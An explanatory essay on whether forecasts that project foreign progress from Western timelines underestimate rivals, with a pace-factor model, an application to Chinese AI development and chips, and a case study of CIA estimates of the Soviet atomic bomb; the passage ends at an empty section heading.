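# Do forecasts based on Western timelines underestimate foreign AI capabilities?

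## What it means to base an estimate on a Western timeline

When a government wants to know how soon another country will have a technology, such as an atomic bomb, a long-range missile or an AI system of a given ability, its analysts rarely have much direct evidence. The other country may hide its programme, and the steps that matter most may still lie ahead. So analysts start from the programme they know best, usually their own, and use the time the United States or an ally took between steps to project the foreign programme's progress. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to the President, says the agency had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what it knew into the future. Do forecasts made this way predict that foreign AI will arrive later than it does?

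Two forecasters can both base an estimate on a Western timeline but make different assumptions. One assumes that "they will take as long as we did". The other assumes that they will take longer because they lack something we had, such as ore, factories, chips, trained people or the freedom to argue. The first forecaster is wrong whenever the foreign programme runs at a different speed. The date will be too late if newcomers can read the published results and skip the dead ends, and too early if they blunder. The second forecaster can also be wrong about the handicap, which may be smaller than it looked or which the other side may find a way round. The second date is always later than the first, so it is more likely to be too late and less likely to be too early, but it is the better estimate if the handicap is real.

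Real estimates mix the Western timeline with beliefs about the foreign country's own constraints. According to Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), CIA analysts in June 1947 allowed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union might match the American pace and have a bomb by January 1950. Their belief that uranium shortages and export controls would slow the Soviet program probably pushed their likelier date back to 1953.

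Most of the evidence on foreign AI concerns China, because it is the only country besides the United States that produces important models in large numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Forecasts about French or Korean AI are too few, and their outcomes too recent, to show a bias in either direction.

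### The formula and its two errors

The *reference timeline* is the dates and durations of the earlier programme, and the *reference interval* is the time that programme took between two of its milestones. American physicists first ran a reactor in December 1942, and the *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) dates the first test of a bomb to 16 July 1945, so the reference interval from reactor to bomb is about 31 months. The *pace factor* is the time the other country needs for a stage divided by the time the reference programme needed, so a factor above 1 means the other country is slower. A forecaster applies a *national discount* when they raise the pace factor because the other country supposedly lacks materials, industry, skills or freedom.

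An estimate based on a reference timeline then has this form:

estimated date = estimated date of the last matched milestone + (pace factor × reference interval)

The last matched milestone is the latest step on the reference timeline that the analyst believes the other country has completed. If that milestone is a small reactor in June 1947, the pace factor is 1 and the interval is 31 months, the formula gives January 1950, the worst case that the CIA's analysts named.

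The *signed error* of an estimate is the estimated date minus the actual date. It is positive when the foreign capability came sooner than estimated, which means that the forecaster underestimated it, and negative when the capability came later. The formula also holds for what really happened, if one puts in the true date of the milestone and the true pace factor. Subtract the second version from the first, and the signed error splits into two parts:

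signed error = (estimated − true date of the milestone) + (estimated − true pace factor) × reference interval

In a hypothetical example, the leading country took 30 months to get from a working prototype to a full test. A second country had a working prototype in January 2020, but analysts abroad believe this happened in July 2020. They also believe the second country is slow and set its pace factor at 1.5, when the true value is 0.8. They add 45 months to July 2020 and expect the test in April 2024. The second country needs only 24 months and carries out the test in January 2022. The estimate is 27 months too late, with six months due to the wrong starting point and 21 due to the wrong pace factor (0.7 × 30).

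An error in the starting point shifts the final date by the same amount however far away that date is, while an error in the pace factor grows with the interval. If the interval had been five years, the same wrong pace factor would have put the estimate off by 42 months, and the wrong starting point still by only six. Over a six-month stage, the pace factor would have put it off by about four months, less than the starting point. An analyst therefore gains most from finding out where the other programme stands today when the event is near, and from getting its speed right when the event is distant.

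The errors can also cancel. If the same analysts had dated the prototype 21 months too early, they would have predicted the right month for the test despite being wrong about both the prototype's date and the time from prototype to test. An accurate date is therefore weak evidence for the assumptions behind it. Nobody can separate the errors at the time, because that requires knowing when the foreign programme actually passed the earlier milestone. For a secret programme, this may not be known until archives open decades later. In many historical cases only the total error is available.

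Bias here means an average signed error that stays above or below zero across many estimates, so one famous miss cannot establish it. Two estimates that miss by +27 and −27 months are both bad, but their errors average to zero and show no lean in either direction. The error also depends on which date one scores, because intelligence estimates often give both an "earliest possible" date and a "most probable" one, and these can be years apart.

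Basing an estimate on a Western timeline is a form of forecasting by analogy, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes as finding past situations that resemble the present one and using their history to project what comes next. *Technology forecasting by analogy-based on social network analysis* (Li, Garces and Daim, 2019) lists "historical uniqueness" and a "lack of inherent necessity" among the known weaknesses of analogies. In other words, the first programme took as long as it did partly because of its budget, its mistakes and the war it was part of, and a second programme need not repeat them.

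The National Research Council describes a more careful way to use analogies, developed by Green and Armstrong. At least five experts each list as many similar cases as they can and rate how similar each one is. An administrator then uses rules set in advance to derive the forecast from the ratings. Analysts who forecast from a Western timeline usually skip these steps. They rely on a single case, which they chose because it was their own and well documented, and they seldom ask how similar it is to the one they are forecasting.

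### A fixed lag instead of a pace

In discussions of AI a second form is at least as common:

estimated date = reference date + fixed lag

Here the forecaster takes the date on which the leading country reached some level of capability and adds a constant lag. This could be seven months, the average by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. The textbook chapter *Technology Forecasting Methods* mentions both analogies and such "lead-lag indicators", and says both are hard to fit into the usual classification of methods.

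A fixed lag looks like a neutral measurement with no assumption about speed in it, but the assumption is there. Suppose the follower reached the previous level *d* months after the leader, and the leader then took *R* months to reach the next one. With a pace factor *p*, the follower's new lag is

*d* + (*p* − 1) × *R*

The lag stays the same only if the pace factor *p* is exactly 1. If the follower starts a stage seven months behind and the leader took 12 months to complete it, the lag shrinks to 4.6 months at a pace factor of 0.8 and grows to 13 at 1.5. Someone who forecasts with a constant lag assumes that the follower will start later but take as long as the leader did. In Epoch AI's data the gap has varied between four and 14 months, so forecasts using a constant lag of seven months would have been up to three months too late and up to seven too early.

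The problem is larger for milestones that nobody has reached yet, because the reference date is itself a forecast and any error in it carries over to the estimate for the other country. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert in the most recent large survey expected "high-level machine intelligence" in 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey only a year before. Anyone who had added seven months to the older figure to get a Chinese date would have had to make that date 13 years earlier too, without having learnt anything about China. If AI in general comes sooner than people expect, every forecast for China built in this way will also be too late. The errors would look like prejudice about China even though the forecasters had only been wrong about AI, so any fair test has to separate the two.

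### Four things an estimate can be about

The forecast "they will have it by 2030" can refer to at least four things. One is the first demonstration, such as a single bomb that explodes or a model that reaches a given score. Another is a quantity, such as fifty bombs or enough chips to run a model for millions of users. A third is deployment, when trained units hold the missile or firms and ministries use the model in their daily work. The fourth is the intention to build at all.

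Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the others. In a July 1948 memorandum, the CIA raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could produce, because new information pointed to larger uranium reserves, yet it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first one. In AI, the gap between demonstration and deployment may be much longer. The survey that gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some of that 69-year gap may come from how the survey worded its questions, but it is large enough that nobody should score a forecast of one against the arrival of the other. An analyst would make the same mistake by using the time the United States took to reach a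 first test to estimate when another country will have an arsenal.

Intention is the only one of these that has no term in the formula. The pace factor describes a country that is already pursuing the capability. If its leaders have not decided to pursue it, another country's history can't show when they will achieve it, and an estimated date really means "by this date, if they try". Analysts may fill the gap by assuming that the other country will make the same choices as their own. The National Research Council calls this *mirror imaging* and defines it as the assumption that everyone else shares one's own beliefs and values. In estimates of technology, the assumption usually extends to methods and the order of the steps. A country that takes another route may never pass the milestone that analysts use to start the timeline, so they keep waiting for it.

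### Some terms from AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and acknowledges that the boundary moves. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, defines the frontier more precisely as the publicly or commercially available model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a given date. That index combines results from many tests into one number, on a scale where GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

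Because the frontier moves, "when will China reach the frontier?" can mean when Chinese models will match today's best American models, or when they will match the best American models at that time. The first may be months away even if the second never happens. A *capability lag* avoids this ambiguity because it is the time between two countries' first models at the same fixed level. "Publicly available" excludes models that companies have finished but not released, so a capability can be first demonstrated some time before the date outsiders record.

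Outsiders measure a model's level with a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions are public, the model may have been trained on them and score higher than its ability justifies. An analyst who trusts such a score will date the milestone too early and overestimate the capabilities of the country that built the model. A *held-out benchmark* uses private questions to prevent this.

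An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people can download and run such models anywhere, including in countries that could not have developed them, so a country can have a capable model without being able to build one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one whose developer does not release the weights, so others cannot freely copy it. They can still test it if the developer sells access. Chinese companies offer both kinds. In Epoch AI's records, DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, while Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an interface for programmers. Forecasters can therefore test these models directly, whereas they could not order a Soviet reactor and run it. The starting point of an AI estimate ought to be far less uncertain than that of a bomb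 estimate, which leaves mostly the pace of progress to argue about.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer part of the other model's ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique in a 2015 paper. A follower can use it to cover a stage in less time than the leader took. But it requires a stronger model to copy from, so it can help a follower catch up more easily than it can help one take the lead.

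*Calibration*, finally, applies to forecasts that come with probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still err in one direction. For example, a forecaster might give date ranges for ten foreign achievements, each with 80% confidence. If eight achievements fall inside their ranges and the other two come earlier, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but both misses are underestimates.

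## Why such estimates might run too low, and why they might run too high

Analysts can forecast a foreign capability too late by dating the country's last milestone too late or by underestimating its pace. Anyone who argues that forecasters underestimate foreign technology has to show that they make one of these errors. Proving that followers are fast isn't enough, because a forecaster who already knows this will set a low pace factor and be right on average. The opposite argument, that forecasters overestimate foreign technology, also needs a premise about what they assume.

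### What a follower gains

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backwardness has advantages, because a country that industrialises late can borrow what earlier ones had to invent. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think this advantage has shrunk greatly for advanced weapons, but they explain how it works. An imitator saves the money that the innovator spent on research and can use it to improve the original. It also avoids the innovator's mistakes, including projects that turn out to be technically impossible. Gilli and Gilli accept that this worked a century ago. In 1905 the Japanese navy sailed mostly British-made warships, and by 1912–13 Japan could commission two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

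Only some of these gains change the pace factor. Suppose the leader spent 30 months between two milestones, 12 of them on an approach that failed and 18 on the one that worked. A follower who knows which one worked needs only 18 months, which gives a pace factor of 0.6. But if the leader had tried both approaches at once with separate teams, the stage would have taken 18 months, and the follower would save money but no time. The Manhattan Project was in a hurry, so it developed several methods of making bomb material in parallel. A follower can save a lot of time if the reference programme searched slowly, but little if it rushed.

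How quickly a follower catches up also depends on how much it knows about the leader's work. A bomb test or a benchmark score proves that the thing is possible, which helps a government decide whether to pay for a programme, but engineers can't learn from it which approach worked. They can learn part of that from publications, and can learn more from researchers hired from the leader. With an open-weight model, they can inspect the design and run the model as often as they like, though they still lack the training data and any record of failed attempts.

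Some countries gain more from espionage than others. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) compares China with the Soviet Union, whose efforts to acquire American technology the CIA described in a 1982 report, and concludes that China can make better use of what it takes. The same stolen file might therefore lower one country's pace factor but not another's. An article on the website China-US Focus makes the more general point that backwardness is an opportunity a country can fail to use.

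If a technology is easy to imitate, the argument from backwardness is a good objection to a forecast that another country will take as long as we did. It is a stronger objection if the forecaster has added extra time because they think the country is less capable. It doesn't apply to a forecast that already accounts for the advantages of following.

### Hidden starting points and unfamiliar routes

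Secrecy makes a forecast's starting point uncertain. Outsiders may learn of a milestone years after a secret programme passes it, so analysts who wait for proof will date milestones late on average. Analysts know this and can allow for progress they haven't seen, but if they allow for too much, they will date milestones too early.

The delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it is usually short, because companies want customers and publish their results. American and Chinese companies both have this delay. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, public release dates will make China look closer to the frontier than it is.

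Mirror imaging, or assuming that others will do things as we would, is a subtler way of getting the start wrong. If foreign engineers skip a step that the Americans took, an analyst who is waiting for that step may think they are behind when they are already past it. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for internal use at the CIA, Richards Heuer argues that major intelligence failures usually come from poor analysis of information rather than a failure to collect it.

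In AI, analysts could easily make this mistake by treating a computer cluster of a given size as a milestone, because American companies have relied on ever larger ones. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, a statement to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese companies have had to find other ways to improve because they lack chips and capital. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing power needed for each answer. Some companies also store the model's numbers at lower precision. An analyst who waited for China to build a cluster of American size before crediting it with a given level of ability would therefore recognize that ability too late.

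Mirror imaging can also make estimates too early. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. A forecaster who assumes that Beijing shares the American companies' goal may predict a state-led push for AGI that doesn't come. Similarly, Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, blames the inflated American estimates of Soviet heavy bombers in the 1950s partly on mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military required. Mirror imaging therefore tends to make estimates late when it concerns methods and early when it concerns goals, and an analyst can make both errors at once.

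### Why copying can be slow

Gilli and Gilli give the most developed argument that followers are slower than people think. They say imitation is worthwhile only if foreign know-how spreads easily and a country can easily acquire the skills and facilities to use it. Both conditions held around 1900, when capital was the main obstacle for an industrial country. Since then weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million.

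Complexity creates the first barrier, because a country needs laboratories, trained workers and accumulated experience, together called *absorptive capacity*, before it can use foreign designs. The Soviet Union learnt from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The second barrier is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain from experience and cannot write down. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) asked whether fears of Chinese cyber-espionage were exaggerated. Mauro Gilli replied that stolen designs may be incomplete or out of date, and may lack instructions for putting the parts together.

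They compare Germany, which quickly imitated the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with China, which was slow to imitate the American F-22 stealth fighter despite foreign investment, trade and large-scale espionage.

This does not necessarily show that the pace factor is above 1, because complexity slows the innovator as well. Gilli and Gilli note that development times have grown from months to years and even decades. The pace factor is a ratio, so it rises only if the imitator slows down more. Their best reason to think so is the innovator's experience. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that Lockheed had already built one stealth aircraft, the F-117, before it won the contract that led to the F-22. An analyst who counts from the start of the F-22 programme leaves out what Lockheed had already learnt. A country without this experience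 hasn't really reached the same milestone, even if it has started the same kind of project. Part of an apparently high pace factor therefore comes from dating the imitator's starting point too early.

Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whose views the article disputes, replied with Shahryar Pasandideh in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019). Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepts the argument for very advanced systems but says that much of the military technology people worry about is easier to master. Many industrial countries could build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether one has them depends largely on choice. He also thinks it is unfair to compare the *Dreadnought* with stealth, because the ship combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth needed new research. He thinks a better modern parallel would be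 precision-guided weapons, which China seems to have mastered more effectively than stealth. He also notes that the article leaves out export controls, patents and the legal arms trade.

Gilli and Gilli answer that the battleship was the most complex weapon of its day and used components that engineers had just invented. They add that the F-22 was also a new arrangement of improved parts, so the two cases are more alike than Farley allows. Mauro Gilli also responded to the objection that a determined state will find a way. He told Gady that China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in ten years, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

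That example is now dated. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* reports that China's long effort to build its own high-performance engines is succeeding, and The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) says that two new Chinese combat aircraft should have ended the idea that the country's industry only copies. Neither article refutes Gilli and Gilli, who said that some countries might catch up with time and effort, and a new design may still perform worse than the American one. But forty years of work on engines means a high pace factor rather than an impassable barrier. Two cases can show that the factor varies widely between technologies, but not what it is for AI.

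### Badly run programmes

Jacques Hymans gives a different reason to expect slow progress in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he said that most dedicated bomb projects up to the 1960s were efficient because well-organised states ran them and let scientists work to a professional standard. Since about 1970, most attempts have come from what he calls "neo-patrimonial" states, where personal rule takes the place of institutions. According to a roundtable on the book by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Hymans argues that only states with proper bureaucracies can cope with a meddling leader. Analysts who look only at a country's money and equipment would miss this and expect the bomb too soon.

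The reviewers in the roundtable praise the book, but Mark Hibbs's review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) is more guarded. He grants that the cases illustrate that good management matters, but distinguishes this from the book's far more ambitious aim, a general theory of how efficiently states run nuclear projects. The later projects also faced export controls and inspections that hardly existed before, and Hymans concedes that these have had some effect in recent years. It is therefore hard to know how much of the slowdown was due to management and how much to these restrictions.

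Hymans's theory gives little reason to expect China to be slow. In Hibbs's account, China is the book's example of a well-run nuclear project. Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority, Nie Rongzhen had unusual freedom to manage the work, and the country tested a device after about five years. An analyst who judged China by its form of government would have grouped it with the slow states and predicted too late a date. Applying Hymans's theory to a new case therefore requires knowing how a country's rulers treat the particular project.

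In AI, the risk he describes is greater for chips than for models. Companies build China's models, but the state has pursued a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. In 2014, the state set a goal of leading in all major parts of the industry by 2030.

### Rewards for giving an early date

Forecasters may also give an earlier date than they expect. Garthoff says that American intelligence officers leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

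A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each month by which an estimate is too late does *k* times as much harm as each month by which it is too early. The date with the lowest expected harm is the one for which

probability that the capability arrives before the estimated date = 1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 4, the analyst should name a date that has only a 20% chance of being too late. An analyst who knows the odds perfectly and follows this rule will overestimate the other country's capabilities four times out of five.

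The bias enters only when someone treats the cautious date as the most likely one. The CIA's memorandum of July 1948 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Garthoff writes that in the early Cold War, the worst-case date for a Soviet attack was usually one and a half to two years away, and stayed that far away as the years passed. But even with such hedging, American estimates of the 1950s erred in both directions. He lists Soviet forces that they put too low, such as medium bombers and army manpower, and others that they put too high, such as submarines.

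Some forecasters also benefit when a rival looks strong. In Garthoff's account, US Air Force intelligence gave much higher figures for Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did, and its figures were the least accurate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies that urged Washington to adopt AI faster than its rivals and won defence contracts in the same period. Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one for $249 million in 2022. This doesn't prove that their claims about China were false. An official who designed export controls has the opposite incentive, to think that China is further behind, because that would suggest the controls work.

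### How the arguments apply to AI's inputs

An AI model needs chips, algorithms, data, skilled people and electricity, and the two lists of arguments bear on each of these differently.

Limited access to chips is the strongest reason to expect China to progress slowly. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Chan says that working around this with older machines yields fewer usable chips at a higher cost. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

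To see what such a gap does to a forecast, suppose that a model's ability depends on *effective compute*, meaning computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If the leader has *k* times as much as the follower and both amounts double at the same rate, then

lag = doubling time × log₂ *k*

If effective compute doubles every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration, a follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is 12 months behind, because it needs two doublings to reach the leader's present level. At that rate, it will still be 12 months behind next year. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, and Microsoft's figure is 4.5 times that. If money turned directly into effective compute, which it doesn't, that difference would mean a lag of about 13 months.

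A country with fewer chips lags behind the leader, but if its supply grows as fast as the leader's, its pace factor is still 1. A forecaster who starts from the level of today's Chinese models has already accounted for the shortage, because those models would be better if their makers had more chips. Raising the pace factor for the same shortage counts it twice and makes the estimate too late. Raising it because of chips makes sense only if China's supply will grow more slowly than America's.

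The lag may well be growing. Every doubling of the ratio *k* adds another doubling time to it, and Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned, as of April 2026, to spend a combined $650 billion that year. He doesn't expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future. But China's chip output is substantial: Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to make 500,000. Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the development of China's chip industry in the longer run. If he is right, the pace factor is higher now than it will be later, and a forecaster who uses today's value for 2035 will expect China to reach a given capability later than it actually does.

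Lithography machines resemble the technology Gilli and Gilli describe, since making one takes rare precision and long experience. Chan cites a report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type, but says commercial use is probably still years away.

AI models are easier to copy than aircraft. Anyone who has a model's weights has the complete working model, while someone who steals an aircraft design still has to build the aircraft. But copying a model doesn't provide the tacit knowledge needed to train the next one. Models can also be useful when they are imperfect. In the second part of their reply to Farley, Gilli and Gilli note that a 0.1% chance of failure is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. A program that writes software can fail far more often and still find buyers. Gilli and Gilli's argument also rests partly on advanced weapons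 needing facilities with no civilian use, whereas an AI company can use the same chips and engineers for commercial and military models.

A better algorithm shortens the lag only while the leader doesn't use it. In the example above, a follower that doubled its efficiency would gain six months, but if it published the method, the leader could adopt it and restore the gap. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and American companies are working on low-precision arithmetic too. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* says that open models help narrow the gap in knowledge. It adds that American frontier models kept improving substantially through scale, even after DeepSeek's success led people to think scale mattered less.

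Distillation lowers the pace factor directly. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and American companies now share information to stop it. Chan thinks the campaigns are serious, but that distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain what Chinese companies have achieved. If he is right, blocking distillation would raise China's pace factor but not stop its progress.

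A shortage of researchers is unlikely to slow China. Chan says that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Some of them work in the United States, which reduces China's own supply, but they can bring experience of American methods back with them if they return. Both countries can use data from the public internet, and Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. That could make China faster in robotics than in language models.

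Electricity probably gives China an advantage. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them, which takes more power for the same amount of computing. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily supply that power, though extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

All of this concerns the first model at a given level, and deployment may have a different pace factor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) says that a state has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at innovation but poor at spreading new technology through its economy, and that assessments based on innovation overrate such a state's chances of sustaining its rise. Chan suggests the opposite, noting that Chinese companies make adoption a priority and that their models have overtaken American ones in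 total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But developers all over the world use that site, so the downloads are weak evidence of how many Chinese factories or hospitals use AI well.

### How a follower can stay close and never overtake

A follower with fewer chips can keep a steady lag if its supply grows as fast as the leader's. Copying can produce the same pattern. Suppose the leader reaches a new level every six months, and the follower takes five months to copy each level but would need nine to reach it alone. The follower's levels then also come six months apart, each five months after the leader's. The measured pace factor is 1, and an analyst might conclude that the two countries are equally good at research.

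A follower can keep pace with the leader by copying even if it is slower at original work. Suppose the leader takes six months to reach each new level and the follower would take nine without copying. If the leader cut off access to its models and papers, the follower's lag would grow by three months with each level. If the leader stood still instead, the follower would catch up within five months, then take nine months to reach the next level because it would have nothing left to copy. To overtake a leader that keeps advancing, the follower would have to cut its time for original work from nine months per level to less than six.

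An analyst can't tell from a record of lags which explanation is right. If chips are the cause, more of them would help a lot and a ban on distillation would change little, but more chips would help less if the cause is copying. Chan thinks efficient algorithms, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation are probably among the things that keep Chinese companies close behind. A forecaster who projects the present lag assumes that the balance between these factors won't change much.

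### When to expect an underestimate

Forecasts will run too low for the foreign country if forecasters, on average, assume too high a pace factor or date the starting point too late, and the other error doesn't cancel it. For example, if the American leaders needed 12 months to get from one level of AI to the next, and inflated benchmark scores make an analyst date a Chinese model's arrival at the first level two months too early, the estimate for the next level will be too late only if the assumed pace factor is more than about 0.17 above the true one. If the analyst has the starting point right, any excess in the pace factor makes the estimate too late. If the analyst assumes a pace factor of 1, the result depends on whether the true one is lower or higher. Distillation and published research push it down, and a chip supply that grows more slowly than America's pushes it up.

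## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. Few forecasts based on an American timeline are as well documented. The analysts wrote down many of their assumptions, the CIA later declassified many of the papers, and Soviet publications eventually revealed when the programme had passed an earlier milestone. These records make it possible to separate the error in the starting point from the error in the pace.

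### What industrialists and scientists expected

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was asking American companies about Soviet industry two months before the first American atomic test. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, quotes from the records. On 21 May 1945, Groves telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford. Read judged Soviet workers by an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow, where he said they had let the machinery wreck itself. He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford, even with the blueprints.

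On 1 June four executives appeared before the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked each of them how long the Soviets would need to reproduce what his company had built.

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont said Hanford had taken 27 months from the basic plans, with help from at least 10,000 other companies. The Soviets would need at least four or five years, even if they already had the plans.
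- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that German scientists might help the Soviets start a pilot plant for separating uranium electromagnetically in nine months, but that a full plant would take at least three years.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide allowed ten years for a gas diffusion plant, which separates uranium by another method. He cut this to a minimum of three if the Soviets obtained all the necessary information by espionage or other means.
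- James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no number of years, but doubted that the Soviets could make sufficiently precise equipment.

Carpenter's answer amounts to a pace factor of 1.8 to 2.2. He said he had raised it because the Soviets would struggle to find skilled workers, technicians and production facilities.

All four were estimating how long plants would take. The Americans had pursued both uranium and plutonium, but a first bomb needs only one of them. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the years that Bucher and Rafferty gave for separating uranium were irrelevant to its date. Carpenter's figure was the relevant one, and it was too high. The Soviets had a finished bomb four years and three months after he spoke, about as long as he had allowed for the plant alone.

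Groves came away more confident. He told Congress that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, and more likely 20. That was two to three times the six and a half years the Americans had taken from the discovery of fission to the bomb, although the physics was no longer new. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints in 1945.

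The scientists who had worked on the bomb gave much earlier dates. In June 1945 a group led by the physicist James Franck estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. The chemist Irving Langmuir told a Senate committee in November 1945 that they would need three. Franck's group was between two and 14 months too early and Langmuir about nine, so they slightly overestimated the Soviet programme. A wartime proposal for international control also gave a figure of three or four years, but according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, neither Stimson nor his adviser Vannevar Bush passed the proposal on to President Roosevelt.

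In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos warned against using the American experience as a guide. They argued that another country could skip many of the experiments because Hiroshima had proved that the bomb worked. Many American physicists had also worked alongside Soviet colleagues in Europe before the war and knew how good they were.

Both camps had policy reasons to favor their own estimates of how long the American monopoly would last. Many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, which seemed more urgent if the monopoly would be short, while Groves wanted to keep the monopoly, which made more sense if it would last. Houghton thinks the scientists lost their influence because they campaigned for international control. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on his later book, Nancy Gallagher goes further and argues that Groves and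 his allies deliberately kept such scientists away from policy and maintained the belief in slow Soviet progress because it suited them.

### The CIA's dates

The CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, made its first estimate in October 1946. Steury reconstructs most of the series of estimates, and Burr's edited collection of declassified documents on the test (2009) adds the interagency estimate of July 1949.

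| Date of estimate | Made by | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | Central Intelligence Group | January 1950 | – |
| December 1947 | CIA | 1951 | "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | – | by January 1951 |
| July 1949 | US agencies jointly | mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method of making bomb material | mid-1953 |
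| 24 August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The early end of the first estimate's range was within a few months of the actual test, but analysts later settled on the late end, mid-1953. The CIA repeated that date five days before the test and again on 20 September, three weeks after it, when an American aircraft had already collected the fallout.

The analysts had learnt very little in the meantime. In the July 1948 memorandum, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the agency had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience, and that nothing received since December required a change in the argument. He did have one report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but a dictator can be impatient even with a programme that is moving as fast as the American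 one did. The intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the memorandum, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, so the mistake was not the CIA's alone.

After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. He was using the estimate's earliest possible date, mid-1950, which was ten months after the test. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, 46 months after the test.

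*Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, by Henry Lowenhaupt, helps explain why the analysts arrived at two such different dates. Lowenhaupt was one of the scientists who moved from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section to the new agency. The engineering officers who ran that section were used to working out the minimum time for a job and then judging how far it was likely to slip. That is a sensible way to plan a construction project, but if the American time is the minimum, the pace factor can't be lower than 1, so every adjustment makes the date later. The American time wasn't really a minimum, because it was the time taken by the first people ever to try.

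### Uranium ore and Bitterfeld calcium

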